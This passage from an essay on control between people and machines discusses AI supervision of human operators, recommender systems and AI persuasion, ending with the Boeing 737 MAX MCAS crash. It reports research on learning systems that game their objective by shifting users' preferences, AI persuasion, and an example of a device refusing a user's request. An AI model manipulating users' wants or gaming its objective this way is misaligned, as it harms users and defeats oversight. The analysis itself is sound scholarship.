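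The harder case is a machine that also understands more, plans further ahead and has more ways of acting than the person giving it goals. She may be unable to tell whether it has met her criterion except by asking it, and it may be able to refuse her. tsvibt says that a request to a free person isn't cybernetic control, because the person can refuse and the one asking isn't superior, and he thinks these two facts are related. By the same reasoning, the person's instructions to the machine become requests once she is no longer superior to it, even if it keeps granting every one.

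She has lost control, but the machine does not yet control her. To do so, it would have to hold something about her at a goal value, for example by setting criteria that she then applies.

Control also seems to depend less on superiority than tsvibt's account suggests. A client usually knows far less law than her lawyer and could not win the case herself. She still sets the goal, and the lawyer works towards it because she can dismiss him and his profession can punish him for ignoring her. tsvibt could reply that this is a different kind of control, or that she is superior in some way that matters more than legal skill. Either way, someone less capable than her delegate needs another way to hold the delegate accountable, and with machines it is often unclear what that would be.

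A delegator can also try to stay ahead by keeping the delegate weak. tsvibt gives the examples of cutting off its access to some domains and punishing it for increasing its control. He calls this domination, whereas the philosophers use that word for being subject to unaccountable power. He calls a delegate ambitious if its control would change the world a great deal when unchecked. He expects such a delegate to be harder to dominate because it is more likely to gain from escaping.

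A machine could also be the one that decides who does which part of a shared task. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) tests whether language-model agents that share control of a maze with a human partner involve the person more when the person is better at a task. An agent that did so reliably would be delegating to a human, reversing the usual roles for that part of the task. The study warns against treating its findings as a reason to reduce human authority in consequential settings.

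### An AI that supervises a human

Christen, Burri and colleagues (2023), in *Who is controlling whom?*, propose deliberately reversing the roles. They consider security work, such as combat, policing and disaster relief, where people must decide quickly with poor information and lives are often at stake. They distinguish an oversight level, where a commander chooses how to carry out a mission, from an operative level, where someone or something carries it out. Sending a drone over a disaster area again is an oversight decision, while setting how high it flies is an operative one. Putting a human or an AI at each level gives four configurations.

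| Configuration | Oversight level | Operative level | Form of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Human | Human | Chain of command |
| B | Human | AI | Meaningful human control |
| C | AI | Human | Advice and veto |
| D | AI | AI | Not discussed, as a "distant possibility" in 2023 |

Most debate concerns configuration B, but the authors think C deserves consideration too. They illustrate both with the same emergency, in which a terrorist's drone, probably carrying a bomb, is flying towards a full sports stadium. Defence drones with net guns can bring it down, but the bomb is likely to explode wherever it lands.

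In configuration B, the AI picks a crash site where it predicts few casualties, and a human operator confirms the choice or vetoes it and picks another. In configuration C, the AI shows the drone's predicted path and the possible crash sites but doesn't recommend one. The operator chooses a site. The AI intervenes if the choice is clearly wrong or if it detects signs that stress is leading the operator to make a mistake.

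Christen and colleagues then imagine a bad outcome. Under B, the AI chooses a park because few people are there. The supervisor, in a hurry, doesn't check who they are. A kindergarten is holding its garden party there, and many children die. People will blame the supervisor, who could hardly have known better. Under C, the operator looks at who is in the park and chooses another site where more people are likely to die. The AI intervenes and recommends the park, and the operator makes the final decision. They conclude that under C, responsibility falls more clearly on a person who actually made a moral choice.

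The comparison is not quite fair to B, because the operator in C checks the park and the supervisor in B does not, which explains most of what follows. A supervisor with time to look could have vetoed the park, and a rushed operator in C might have chosen it herself. Changing the order may well make checking more likely, because someone who has to choose a site has more reason to look than someone who only has to approve one, but this claim about how people behave needs evidence.

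### The evidence for changing the order

Christen and colleagues cite two studies that some of them worked on. They report that, in lunar lander, people correctly predicted whether a landing would succeed 68% of the time when a human was flying, but only 58% of the time when an AI was. If supervisors cannot tell when an AI is about to fail, they will struggle to intervene in time.

In the published version of the study, by Kandul and colleagues, 119 students first played 30 rounds themselves and landed successfully about one time in ten. They then watched the first half to three-quarters of each recorded landing and bet on the result. The researchers had chosen recordings in which the AI and the human did equally well, so a difference in skill does not explain why the AI was harder to predict. The average gap in prediction accuracy was about nine percentage points, and it was similar whether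 or not the students knew who was flying, which suggests that the AI's unfamiliar way of landing caused it. The students did not notice the gap. Those who landed better themselves were more confident in their predictions but no more accurate.

Since 60% of the recorded landings succeeded, always predicting success would have been slightly more accurate than the students' predictions about the AI. But it would have missed every crash, whereas students who knew the AI was flying predicted 54% of its crashes. The paper notes that a right answer earned the same reward whether the landing succeeded or failed, while real supervisors mostly watch for rare failures.

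The lander study gives a reason to doubt configuration B, but not yet a reason to prefer C. Its main limitation for C is that it measured how well people predict machines and other people, while an AI supervisor would have to predict people's mistakes. Christen and colleagues say that this ability needs to be established before anyone adopts C.

In the other study, *Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022), 428 people played drone operators who either brought down a terrorist's drone or delivered gas masks after a chemical accident. Each participant worked with a human expert and an AI expert, whose advice was equally good. For some participants the expert advised, and for others the expert decided and the participant could veto. The averages below show how much participants trusted the expert and how morally responsible they held each party for the harm, where 7 means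 "very responsible".

| Measure | Human expert | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust overall | 5.11 | 5.36 |
| Trust in ability | 5.15 | 5.66 |
| Moral trust | 5.00 | 4.46 |
| Moral responsibility | 4.39 | 2.64 |

Christen and colleagues report that people trusted the AI more than the human expert overall, but less on moral matters, and many said that words such as "sincere" did not fit the AI at all. People also held the AI less responsible than the human expert, and less responsible than its programmer (3.69) or its seller (3.81). In the last two of their four decisions with each expert, they overrode the AI less often than the human.

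Whether the expert advised or decided made no significant difference to participants' trust or to how responsible they felt. This counts somewhat against the view of Christen and colleagues, who expect the order of decisions to affect responsibility. It doesn't refute that view, because participants had the last word in both conditions, so the study never gave an AI the final say over a human. Participants were also asked about their own responsibility and that of the experts, not about how outsiders would assign blame.

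### Whether a veto is control

A single veto is usually only influence, because it blocks an action without holding anything at a goal value. Tolmeijer and colleagues gave participants choices such as one between three sites, the first with an 83% chance of killing 34 people, the second with a 51% chance of killing 87, and the third with a 48% chance of killing 92. The expected deaths are about 28, 44 and 44. If an AI may veto one site, the operator still chooses between the other two.

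Repeated vetoes, by contrast, can give the AI control over where the drone comes down, even though the operator always chooses first. An AI whose limit is 30 expected deaths will block the second and third sites whenever the operator chooses them, leaving only the first. With *n* options, *n* − 1 vetoes are enough to decide the outcome. This only works if there is enough time, and participants had 30 seconds for each decision. If the AI blocks every choice until time runs out, it has not determined a crash site, and the drone reaches the stadium.

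It also matters who can override the veto. If the operator can dismiss it by pressing a key, the veto is only advice that delays her by a second. If she needs a colleague's consent, the AI can block her when she acts alone, but not when the two of them agree. Christen and colleagues leave open when people should be able to override a veto, yet this largely determines whether "AI control" is the right name for their proposal. In their stadium example, the AI recommends the park and the operator decides, so she controls the choice of site throughout.

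Even if the veto is binding, someone could still say that humans are in control because humans designed it. The answer is the same as to the earlier rejoinder about borrowed goals. A commander who sets the limit of 30 deaths controls the operator's choice through the AI, and the AI controls it too, just as the doctor and the pump both control the sleeping woman's blood sugar. But the commander and the operator are different people, so "humans remain in control" is true of the commander and not, in this respect, of the operator. Christen and colleagues set aside decisions about how to design a system and whether to use it, so their four configurations include the operator but not the commander.

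### Machines that move the body

All of these machines except the insulin pump act on a person through her decisions. Other machines move her body without waiting for her to decide. In electrical muscle stimulation, electrodes on the skin make a muscle contract. An exoskeleton is a powered frame that moves or supports the wearer's limbs. Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies*, report on a five-day workshop where 24 researchers discussed such devices. They observe that research on computer use has mostly assumed a user who commands and a computer that responds, and that these devices often reverse the roles.

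One of their definitions of control, close to the engineers', is the ability to change a state in order to achieve a goal. Their clearest example is a treadmill that adjusts its speed to a runner's pulse. If she sets a goal of 130 beats a minute and her pulse climbs to 140, the belt slows until her pulse comes back down. Control is mutual but in different respects, because the machine controls her heart rate while she controls the machine's goal, which she can change as she runs.

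Muscle stimulation is a harder case because it can bypass the person's decision completely. Researchers have used it to press a camera's shutter button with the user's own finger, faster than she could react. Another system moves a user's hand to draw how air flows around a model car, even if she doesn't understand the physics. Drawing the lines this way doesn't mean she has learned how, and if she still can't draw them after the electrodes come off, she needs the machine to do it.

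Mueller and colleagues propose four dimensions for describing how control shifts between a body and a computer. Applied to three of their examples, they give something like this:

| Dimension | Treadmill | Shutter button | Exoskeleton after an injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agency*: how far the user is, or feels, in control | High, as she moves her own legs and can step off | Almost none over the press itself | Low at first, rising as she recovers |
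| *Directness*: whether control is explicit or implicit | Implicit, through the speed of the belt | Explicit, through her muscles | Explicit, through the frame |
| *Initiation*: who starts a change in control | The runner, by switching it on | The machine, at the right moment | The patient, the machine or a therapist |
| *Transparency*: whether she can see the control | She feels the belt slow down | She may notice only after the press | She may miss small corrections |

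The agency dimension combines being in control with feeling in control, and a person can have one without the other. Mueller and colleagues note that a computer may explicitly control someone's body without her being aware of it. Even a slight movement caused by the machine can change whether people feel they did something themselves. A designer who measured only the feeling could improve the score by hiding the machine's part, without giving the user any more control.

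A person can also resist the machine. Mueller and colleagues point out that users who don't trust a system may tense their muscles, which interferes with it. Some devices can therefore control a body only if its owner cooperates, though others are strong enough to make resistance difficult or impossible in the moment.

The four dimensions do not include whose goal the machine is pursuing, which is the source of the problem in several of the workshop's examples. An exoskeleton may apply force as though its wearer were exercising when she is gently lifting a child. A car may brake for a small animal when the driver would have kept going to avoid being hit from behind. In another example, a user asks a system to help her walk, and it refuses because she is overweight and ought to walk unaided. The machine might then control how much support her legs get, against her express wish, to reach a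 goal she may have chosen herself months earlier.

When someone else sets the goal, the same equipment can serve very different purposes. The paper's examples include devices that keep inattentive workers away from dangerous machinery and devices that might help people resist an addiction. The paper also warns that people could use such systems to control others. It notes that electronic tags already monitor offenders and that later devices may control them more precisely. A worker and an offender might wear the same device, with the same scores on all four dimensions, and differ only in who set its target and whether they could take it off.

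## How machines change what their users do and want

A speed bump has no sensor, goal value or moving parts, yet drivers slow down for it. The French sociologist Bruno Latour uses it in *Pandora's Hope* (1999) to show how people delegate work to objects. A university wants cars to go slowly on its campus. Instead of putting up a sign or posting an officer at the roadside, it builds a speed bump, which slows cars day and night without an officer there.

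The bump also gives drivers a different reason to slow down. They slow down to protect their suspension, rather than to avoid endangering students as they would when obeying the sign. The result is usually the same, except that the bump also jolts ambulances, which an officer would wave through.

Benson-Tilsen would not call this delegation in the full sense, because a speed bump, like a hammer, has no criteria to apply. Latour uses the word more widely, to include cases where an object without aims carries out part of a person's aim and goes on doing so after she has left or changed her mind.

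A technology can change what people do without anyone intending it to. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues in *Moralizing Technology* (2011) that technologies mediate between people and their world, helping to shape what people perceive and do. One of his main examples is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The scan shows the fetus as separate from the mother and lets doctors measure it against norms for its age. The fetus becomes a possible patient, and the parents may have to decide whether to test further or even whether to continue the pregnancy. Once scans are routine, declining one is also a decision.

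People's goals can also change. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner describes "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to the means available. Suppose a school buys a machine that marks multiple-choice tests. At first the teachers use it to check part of what they want pupils to learn. Some years later they mostly teach what it can mark, and have begun to think of a good education in those terms.

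Winner complains that studies of technology tend to list its social effects and then leave "mankind" to decide whether these will be good or evil. Reverse adaptation makes that conclusion even less satisfactory. If the teachers judge the marking machine by standards they acquired from using it, their approval is weak evidence that it serves them well.

### Lee on coevolution

The computer scientist Edward Lee denies that people ever had control of technology, and he bases this on a comparison with evolution. In *Are We In Control?*, Lee (2022) calls the belief that technology results from top-down design "digital creationism". He borrows an argument from the French philosopher Alain, who observed that boatbuilders copy the boats that come back, so one could say the sea itself fashions the boats. In Lee's version, users are the sea in which software sinks or floats, but technology also shapes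 the users. For example, the programmers who write software learn to program from other software. He concludes that people and technology coevolve.

Lee asks whether engineers, programmers, business leaders or users determine the outcome of technology development. Plausibly none of them do, since nobody holds the development of technology as a whole at a goal value over decades. But this is only one variable, at a very high level, and people still control variables at lower levels. A boatbuilder who can't choose which designs will survive still decides where to put the mast, and a sailor still steers the boat.

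Coevolution, like Glanville's circle of rain, sun and sea, is not mutual control. So Lee's argument counts against the claim that humans control machines, at least at this level, but it does not show that machines control humans.

Lee thinks machines make their users more predictable, because advertisers can more reliably show predictable people something they will click on. He also says that political extremists are more predictable than moderates. If he is right, machines push their users in a definite direction, and researchers can model and test this effect.

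### What would turn influence into control

Someone who thinks that control runs only from humans to machines can accept nearly all of this and say that bumps, scanners and marking machines influence people, as hills and weather do, without controlling them. She is right about the bump, because it will not change if drivers buy softer suspension and start taking it faster.

But suppose the university wants cars to pass at 20 km/h. It measures their speed every month and raises the bump whenever the average increases. The university now controls the drivers' speed through the bump, because it corrects for the softer suspension. If it replaces the bump with a traffic light that turns red whenever an approaching car is going too fast, the light itself measures and corrects the speed.

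Correction towards a target, then, turns the bump's influence into control. Someone could correct what people want in the same way. A car poster influences what people want, but it has no way to measure its effect. Recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or products to show each user, are better candidates for this kind of control because they constantly measure how users respond.

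### A recommender with two items

A small model shows what such a system could gain from changing its user. In each round, the system shows her either item A or item B. She clicks on A with chance *p* and on B with chance 0.8(1 − *p*), so *p* stands for how much she wants A. It starts at 0.4. Each showing of A closes a tenth of the gap between *p* and 1, and each showing of B cuts *p* by a tenth. After *t* showings of A in a row, *p* is therefore 1 − 0.6 × 0.9ᵗ, and after *t* showings of B it is 0.4 × 0.9ᵗ. Adding up the chances of a click gives these results:

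| What the system shows | Expected clicks, first round | Expected clicks, ten rounds | *p* after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A every time | 0.40 | 6.09 | 0.79 |
| B every time | 0.48 | 5.92 | 0.14 |

A system that considers only the next click starts by showing B. This makes the user want A even less, so the system keeps showing B. A system that plans ten rounds ahead shows A every time, and none of the other 1,023 possible orders would get more clicks. It trails the first system for seven rounds and moves slightly ahead in the eighth.

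Both systems change what the user wants, but only the planner benefits. If *p* had stayed at 0.4, B would have received 4.8 clicks and A only 4, so A's advantage comes entirely from changing what the user wants. The short-sighted system causes such changes as a side effect, which plays no part in its choices.

It is less clear that the planner *controls* what she wants. Suppose a friend's remark lowers *p* to 0.35 just before the first round. A system meant to raise *p* to a target value would now have to raise it further. The planner instead shows B every time, because that now earns more, and drives *p* down to 0.12. It has no target for her wants and will push them in whichever direction earns more.

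With a longer horizon, the difference narrows. A system that plans fifty rounds ahead shows A whatever the starting value of *p*, so every user ends up wanting A. But the system is still like the large stove that heated a room to 25 °C without regulating its temperature. If the user's friends reduce *p* by a twentieth of its value after every round, *p* settles at around two-thirds, and the system cannot correct for their influence because it already shows A every time.

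Suppose someone gives the system a target of *p* = 0.8, and it shows A whenever *p* is below the target and B otherwise. Once *p* reaches the target, it stays between 0.72 and 0.82, and it returns to that range after a disturbance unless the disturbance is too large or constant. This system does control what the user wants, but over the first ten rounds it shows her exactly what the ten-round planner would have shown her. An observer could tell the two apart only by disturbing *p*, as in Powers's test.

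### Research on preference shifts

The idea that a learning system might change its users to predict them better goes back at least to Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive "present" if acting on it would improve the system's score. A present incentive is "revealed" if the system would learn to act on it, given enough capacity and training, and "hidden" otherwise. In the two-item model, the ten-round incentive to raise *p* is hidden from the short-sighted system, which ignores every round after the next.

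In the simplest test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Zero is the best guess for each, but guessing more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other vary less in the next round, so the learner can "cheat" by making its own task easier. Learners with ordinary training did not cheat. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners then cheated, although the measure of success had not changed.

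On a simulated news site, the outer loop also made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The researchers had built the possibility of drift into the simulation, so the result doesn't show how common drift is on real sites. They also tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier effects. This worked in the simple tests but not on the news site. The worry is that an engineer could make a system benefit from changing its users just by choosing a different training method, without anyone intending it.

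Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared short-sighted recommenders with ones trained for long-term engagement. They represented simulated users' tastes as points on a circle. Users chose less randomly in some regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement from users whose tastes lay there. Both kinds moved users' tastes towards one spot, but the long-term recommenders did so much more strongly.

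They also asked by whose standards the recommendations were any good. A user's current tastes are a poor standard if the recommender has just changed them, so they added two others. One is the tastes she started with. The other is the tastes she would have developed if a recommender had shown her items at random, which they use as a rough substitute for having no recommender at all. Higher scores are better:

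| Simulated recommender | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By tastes under random showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the other two standards added to its goal | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scores best when judged by the tastes it has produced and worst by the other two standards. The two-item model gives a milder version of the same result. A scores higher than B by the user's changing wants (6.09 to 5.92), but lower by her initial wants (4.00 to 4.80) and by the wants she would have had if items had been shown at random (4.35 to 4.52).

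Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-term system would act on its incentive to shift users' tastes, and that real users are more complicated. Their simulation shows that Lee's claim about predictability describes a coherent mechanism, and that a designer who wants to avoid the problem may have to give up some engagement. It cannot confirm the claim, because they assumed that more predictable users are more profitable.

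Later work has not found a standard that everyone should use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining what an AI should aim for when it can influence what people want. Each either may permit undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. For example, a system judged only by a user's initial wants gets no credit for introducing her to music she comes to love, while one judged by her later wants gets credit for making her easier to please.

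*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting the size and speed of the change instead. A system would have a total budget for how far it may shift someone's preferences over a period, and a maximum for each step. If we measure the shift as the change in *p*, a budget of 0.3 over ten rounds would rule out showing A every time, which moves *p* by 0.39, but allow showing B every time, which moves it by 0.26. These limits restrain the planner without requiring anyone to say what the user ought to want. But a small change can still be a bad one, and someone has to choose the budget. According to the paper, the right baseline for measuring a change also depends on a person's culture and stage of life.

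The models so far treat the user as someone who clicks and changes. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to keep their preferences from changing too much. Under certain conditions, the recommendations eventually stop having any direct effect on such a user's opinion, though she also consumes less content. She has a target for her opinion and corrects for the recommender's influence as a disturbance, so in this respect she is the controller. To do this, she has to notice that her opinion is changing, which people often fail to do.

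### Experiments on real feeds

Two of the most informative field experiments took place on X, formerly Twitter. In the first, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed users' feeds without the company's help. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 people installed a browser extension that could reorder the posts they saw. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For the first three days, the extension changed nothing. For the next seven, it moved those posts down the feed for some participants and up for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

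Participants then rated how warmly they felt towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the long-term change in American partisan feeling. The estimates are uncertain, and the 95% interval for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Anger and sadness also changed by four or five points out of 100 while people were reading, but those effects were gone by the final survey.

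Most participants (74%) reported no effect on their experience of X. According to a report by Northeastern University, the researchers removed nothing from anyone's feed, so reordering posts was enough to change how people felt. This is a problem for the reactive user, who cannot easily resist an influence she doesn't notice.

The reordering had no significant effect on how often people used X, reposted or liked posts. At least over one week, then, moving these feelings in either direction would have done little to help a system optimized only for engagement. The experiment shows that the order of posts in a feed can affect partisan hostility, but it does not show that X's own algorithm raises it.

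*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between a feed selected by its algorithm and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one or the other for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

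Within that quarter, those who had to switch to the algorithm's feed became somewhat more conservative than those who stayed put:

- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.
- They were 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

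The shift on an index of all the policy and news questions was small, at 0.12 standard deviations. The users' party allegiance and their hostility towards the other side did not change detectably.

Among people who had been using the algorithm's feed, switching it off had no detectable effect on political attitudes, which matches the finding of an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to a lasting effect of the algorithm, which led people to follow conservative activists whom they kept following after it was switched off. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in those of people who had not.

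The users' opinions did not tend to return to what they had been once the algorithm was off, because the users' own choices now kept its influence going. A room, by contrast, drifts back towards the outside temperature when someone turns off the thermostat. A user can turn off the algorithm to control what it shows her from then on, but this doesn't undo its effect on whom she follows and what she thinks.

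The researchers discuss a weakness in this explanation. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey did not measure, such as how much they want to control what they see, and this could account for some of the asymmetry. The results also come from one platform in one year, and the company can change its algorithm at any time.

The results also do not show that X was controlling anyone's politics. Its algorithm favoured conservative posts, which made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, but it favoured popular posts far more strongly. Posts averaged 13,212 likes in the algorithmic feed and 2,781 in the chronological one. An algorithm that pursues engagement could move users' opinions without having a goal value for those opinions.

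Researchers can also choose to push users in a particular direction. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) recruited 9,386 social media users in 2024 and tested five alternative ways of ranking their feeds, four of them designed to reduce polarization. It found statistically significant effects on polarization, on how often users had positive experiences and on their active time on the platforms. People set the aim of these rankers, but that alone does not make the rankers controllers of opinion. A ranker that never checks how polarized its users are cannot adjust to changes in their polarization, so it is closer to the fixed speed bump than to the traffic light.

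### AI systems that argue

A conversation gives a machine more information about a person than a feed does, because each reply is a clue to what the person thinks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. They were not told which they were talking to. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

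The human persuaders included the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points on average, 4.6 points less than AI did. After two training sessions with the AI that had beaten them, 43 of the debaters came back and reached 9.7 points, still about four short of the AI.

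The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while trained debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the debaters. Across groups, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how much it persuaded participants. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could barely tell when a partner's claims were false.

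The fourth experiment measured behaviour. An AI, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, each tried to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

In one respect these conversations come closer to control than anything on X, because the researchers gave the AI a direction in which to move the other person's opinion, and it could adapt each message to that person's last reply. But Dennett's definition requires a controller to be able to put people into whichever state it aims for, and the AI fell far short of that. Fewer than half (48%) of those who began by opposing the proposal ended up supporting it, though this was more than the 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

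When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, there was also no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Participants were paid to talk by text with a stranger for about 15 minutes, and people may respond differently when they can close the window or when they are arguing with a friend.

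One conversation may not change a user's opinion for long, just as a boiler that fires once does not keep a room warm. The researchers do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so a company could in principle have its chatbot find out what a user thinks, argue with her and return to the subject whenever her opinion slipped back. If that worked, the company would be controlling her opinion through the chatbot.

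## When the human supervisor is in control only on paper

A hospital can give a night nurse the right to switch off any of forty insulin pumps. If the first sign of a fault is a patient's collapse, she has the authority to override the pump but can't do it in time. She may also switch off the wrong one if she doesn't understand the pumps. An organisation can easily give a supervisor authority, but the supervisor's ability to use it depends on the machine's design, the supervisor's training and how much else the supervisor has to do.

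Engineers have long sorted automated systems by how much authority the computer has. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, reproduce a well-known ten-level scale. At level 5 the computer acts only if a human approves, at level 6 it informs the human in plenty of time to stop it, and at level 7 it acts first and informs the human afterwards. But a supervisor who cannot tell which actions to stop has no more control at level 6 than at level 7.

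### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates over autonomous weapons, where many governments endorsed it without saying what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They point out that a person can be "in the loop" and yet influence only the parts of a process that matter least, or know so little that she just presses a button when a light comes on.

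Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it would have responded to a strong reason to act differently, and if that process was her own. Someone whose agoraphobia stops her from going outside to help an injured neighbour fails the first test, and someone acting under the effects of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, and turn the two tests into conditions on the machine.

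The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. One example of a failure is a program that told wolves from huskies in photographs without a mistake, but did so by looking for snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. To meet the condition, a system has to respond to the right facts, and would have to behave differently if those facts were different. It must also respond to what people would want done about them. If there are children at a target, the commander's reasons would change, so the weapon's behaviour has to change too.

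The reasons a system tracks can belong to someone other than its operator. A self-driving car that obeys the speed limit against its passenger's wishes may be tracking the reasons of lawmakers. The reasons can also be bad. If a commander carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as under meaningful human control and the commander as guilty.

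The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand what it can do, or be in a position to understand it. The same person must also recognise that others may rightly hold her to account for the system's effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then no one meets both requirements, even though none of them intends any harm.

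### Lion Air flight 610

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some situations. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the reading became too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. According to Aerospace America, disconnecting the autopilot did not stop MCAS because the two systems were separate.

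KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian inquiry, describes what happened to one of these aircraft. On 28 October 2018 a mechanic replaced its left sensor with one that read 21 degrees wrong, and the installation test did not reveal the error. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to use two cutout switches that remove electrical power from the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain reported several warnings afterwards but did not mention the switches.

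The aircraft took off again at 06:20 the next morning with 189 people on board. The captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. When the crew raised the flaps two minutes later, the stabiliser moved nose-down for about ten seconds and the aircraft lost about 600 feet. They lowered the flaps, then raised them again at 06:25, and the following exchange began at once. In it, trim is the position of the stabiliser, and a higher number means a higher nose.

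| Time | MCAS trims nose down for | Captain trims nose up for | Trim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:25:27 | 2 seconds | 6 seconds | 6.19 |
| 06:25:40 | 6 seconds | 8 seconds | 6.27 |
| 06:26:00 | 7 seconds | 6 seconds | 5.59 |
| 06:26:17 | 4 seconds | 4 seconds | 5.6 |
| 06:26:29 | 3 seconds | 3 seconds | 5.0 |
| 06:26:45 | 3 seconds | 6 seconds | 5.83 |

Each time the captain pressed a thumb switch on his control column, MCAS stopped, and nearly every time it started again about five seconds after he let go. KNKT's timeline shows 17 activations in a little over four minutes. Meanwhile the first officer looked for the unreliable airspeed checklist and then read it aloud, while also answering a controller who gave the flight six new headings in less than four minutes. Neither pilot identified the problem as a runaway stabiliser.

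According to a presentation by the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF (2020), the captain handed control to the first officer about 54 seconds before the crash. The first officer trimmed nose-up less and for shorter periods, and the force on the control column rose to 103 pounds (about 47 kg). MCAS activated 24 times in all. Everyone on board died. Less than five months later, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia after another faulty sensor reading set off MCAS.

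### Who controlled what

| Period | What MCAS did | Who kept the nose up |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October, after the cutout | Had no effect, because the crew had cut the power | The crew, trimming by hand |
| 29 October, 06:25 to 06:29 | Lowered the nose 17 times | The captain |
| The last minute | Went on lowering the nose | Nobody |

For those four minutes, the captain controlled the aircraft's pitch in the engineers' sense. He kept bringing the trim back to between 5 and 6.3 units, despite a disturbance that returned every few seconds. He was like the heater that held a room at 24 °C while a cooler ran against it, with only the fuel bill to show the conflict. Here the main sign was how often he pressed his thumb switch, and the first officer, busy with the checklist, may not have noticed. Leeham News, a trade publication, suggests that the captain may have been countering MCAS by instinct,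 which would explain why he gave the first officer no instructions about it when he handed over.

The crew also had the authority and the means to stop MCAS for good at any moment, using the cutout switches. But neither the aircraft's manual nor their training had covered MCAS, so the switches gave them an option they would not use, like the delivery company's spare vans that never leave the garage.

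Boeing had decided what pilots would know. The fullest account of its decisions is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff. According to the committee:

- Boeing made MCAS vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and rejected the idea of an MCAS indicator light.
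- It designed the aircraft so that existing 737 pilots would need only "Level B" training, which does not require a simulator, and references to MCAS disappeared from the pilots' materials.
- The chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it.
- One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken about ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a test scenario, with a "catastrophic" result.

An alert meant to warn the crew that the sensors disagreed was not working either. The Seattle Times reports that Boeing had discovered the fault in 2017 but hadn't fixed it. In its safety analysis, Boeing had assumed that pilots would trim against an unwanted nose-down movement, and the captain did so repeatedly.

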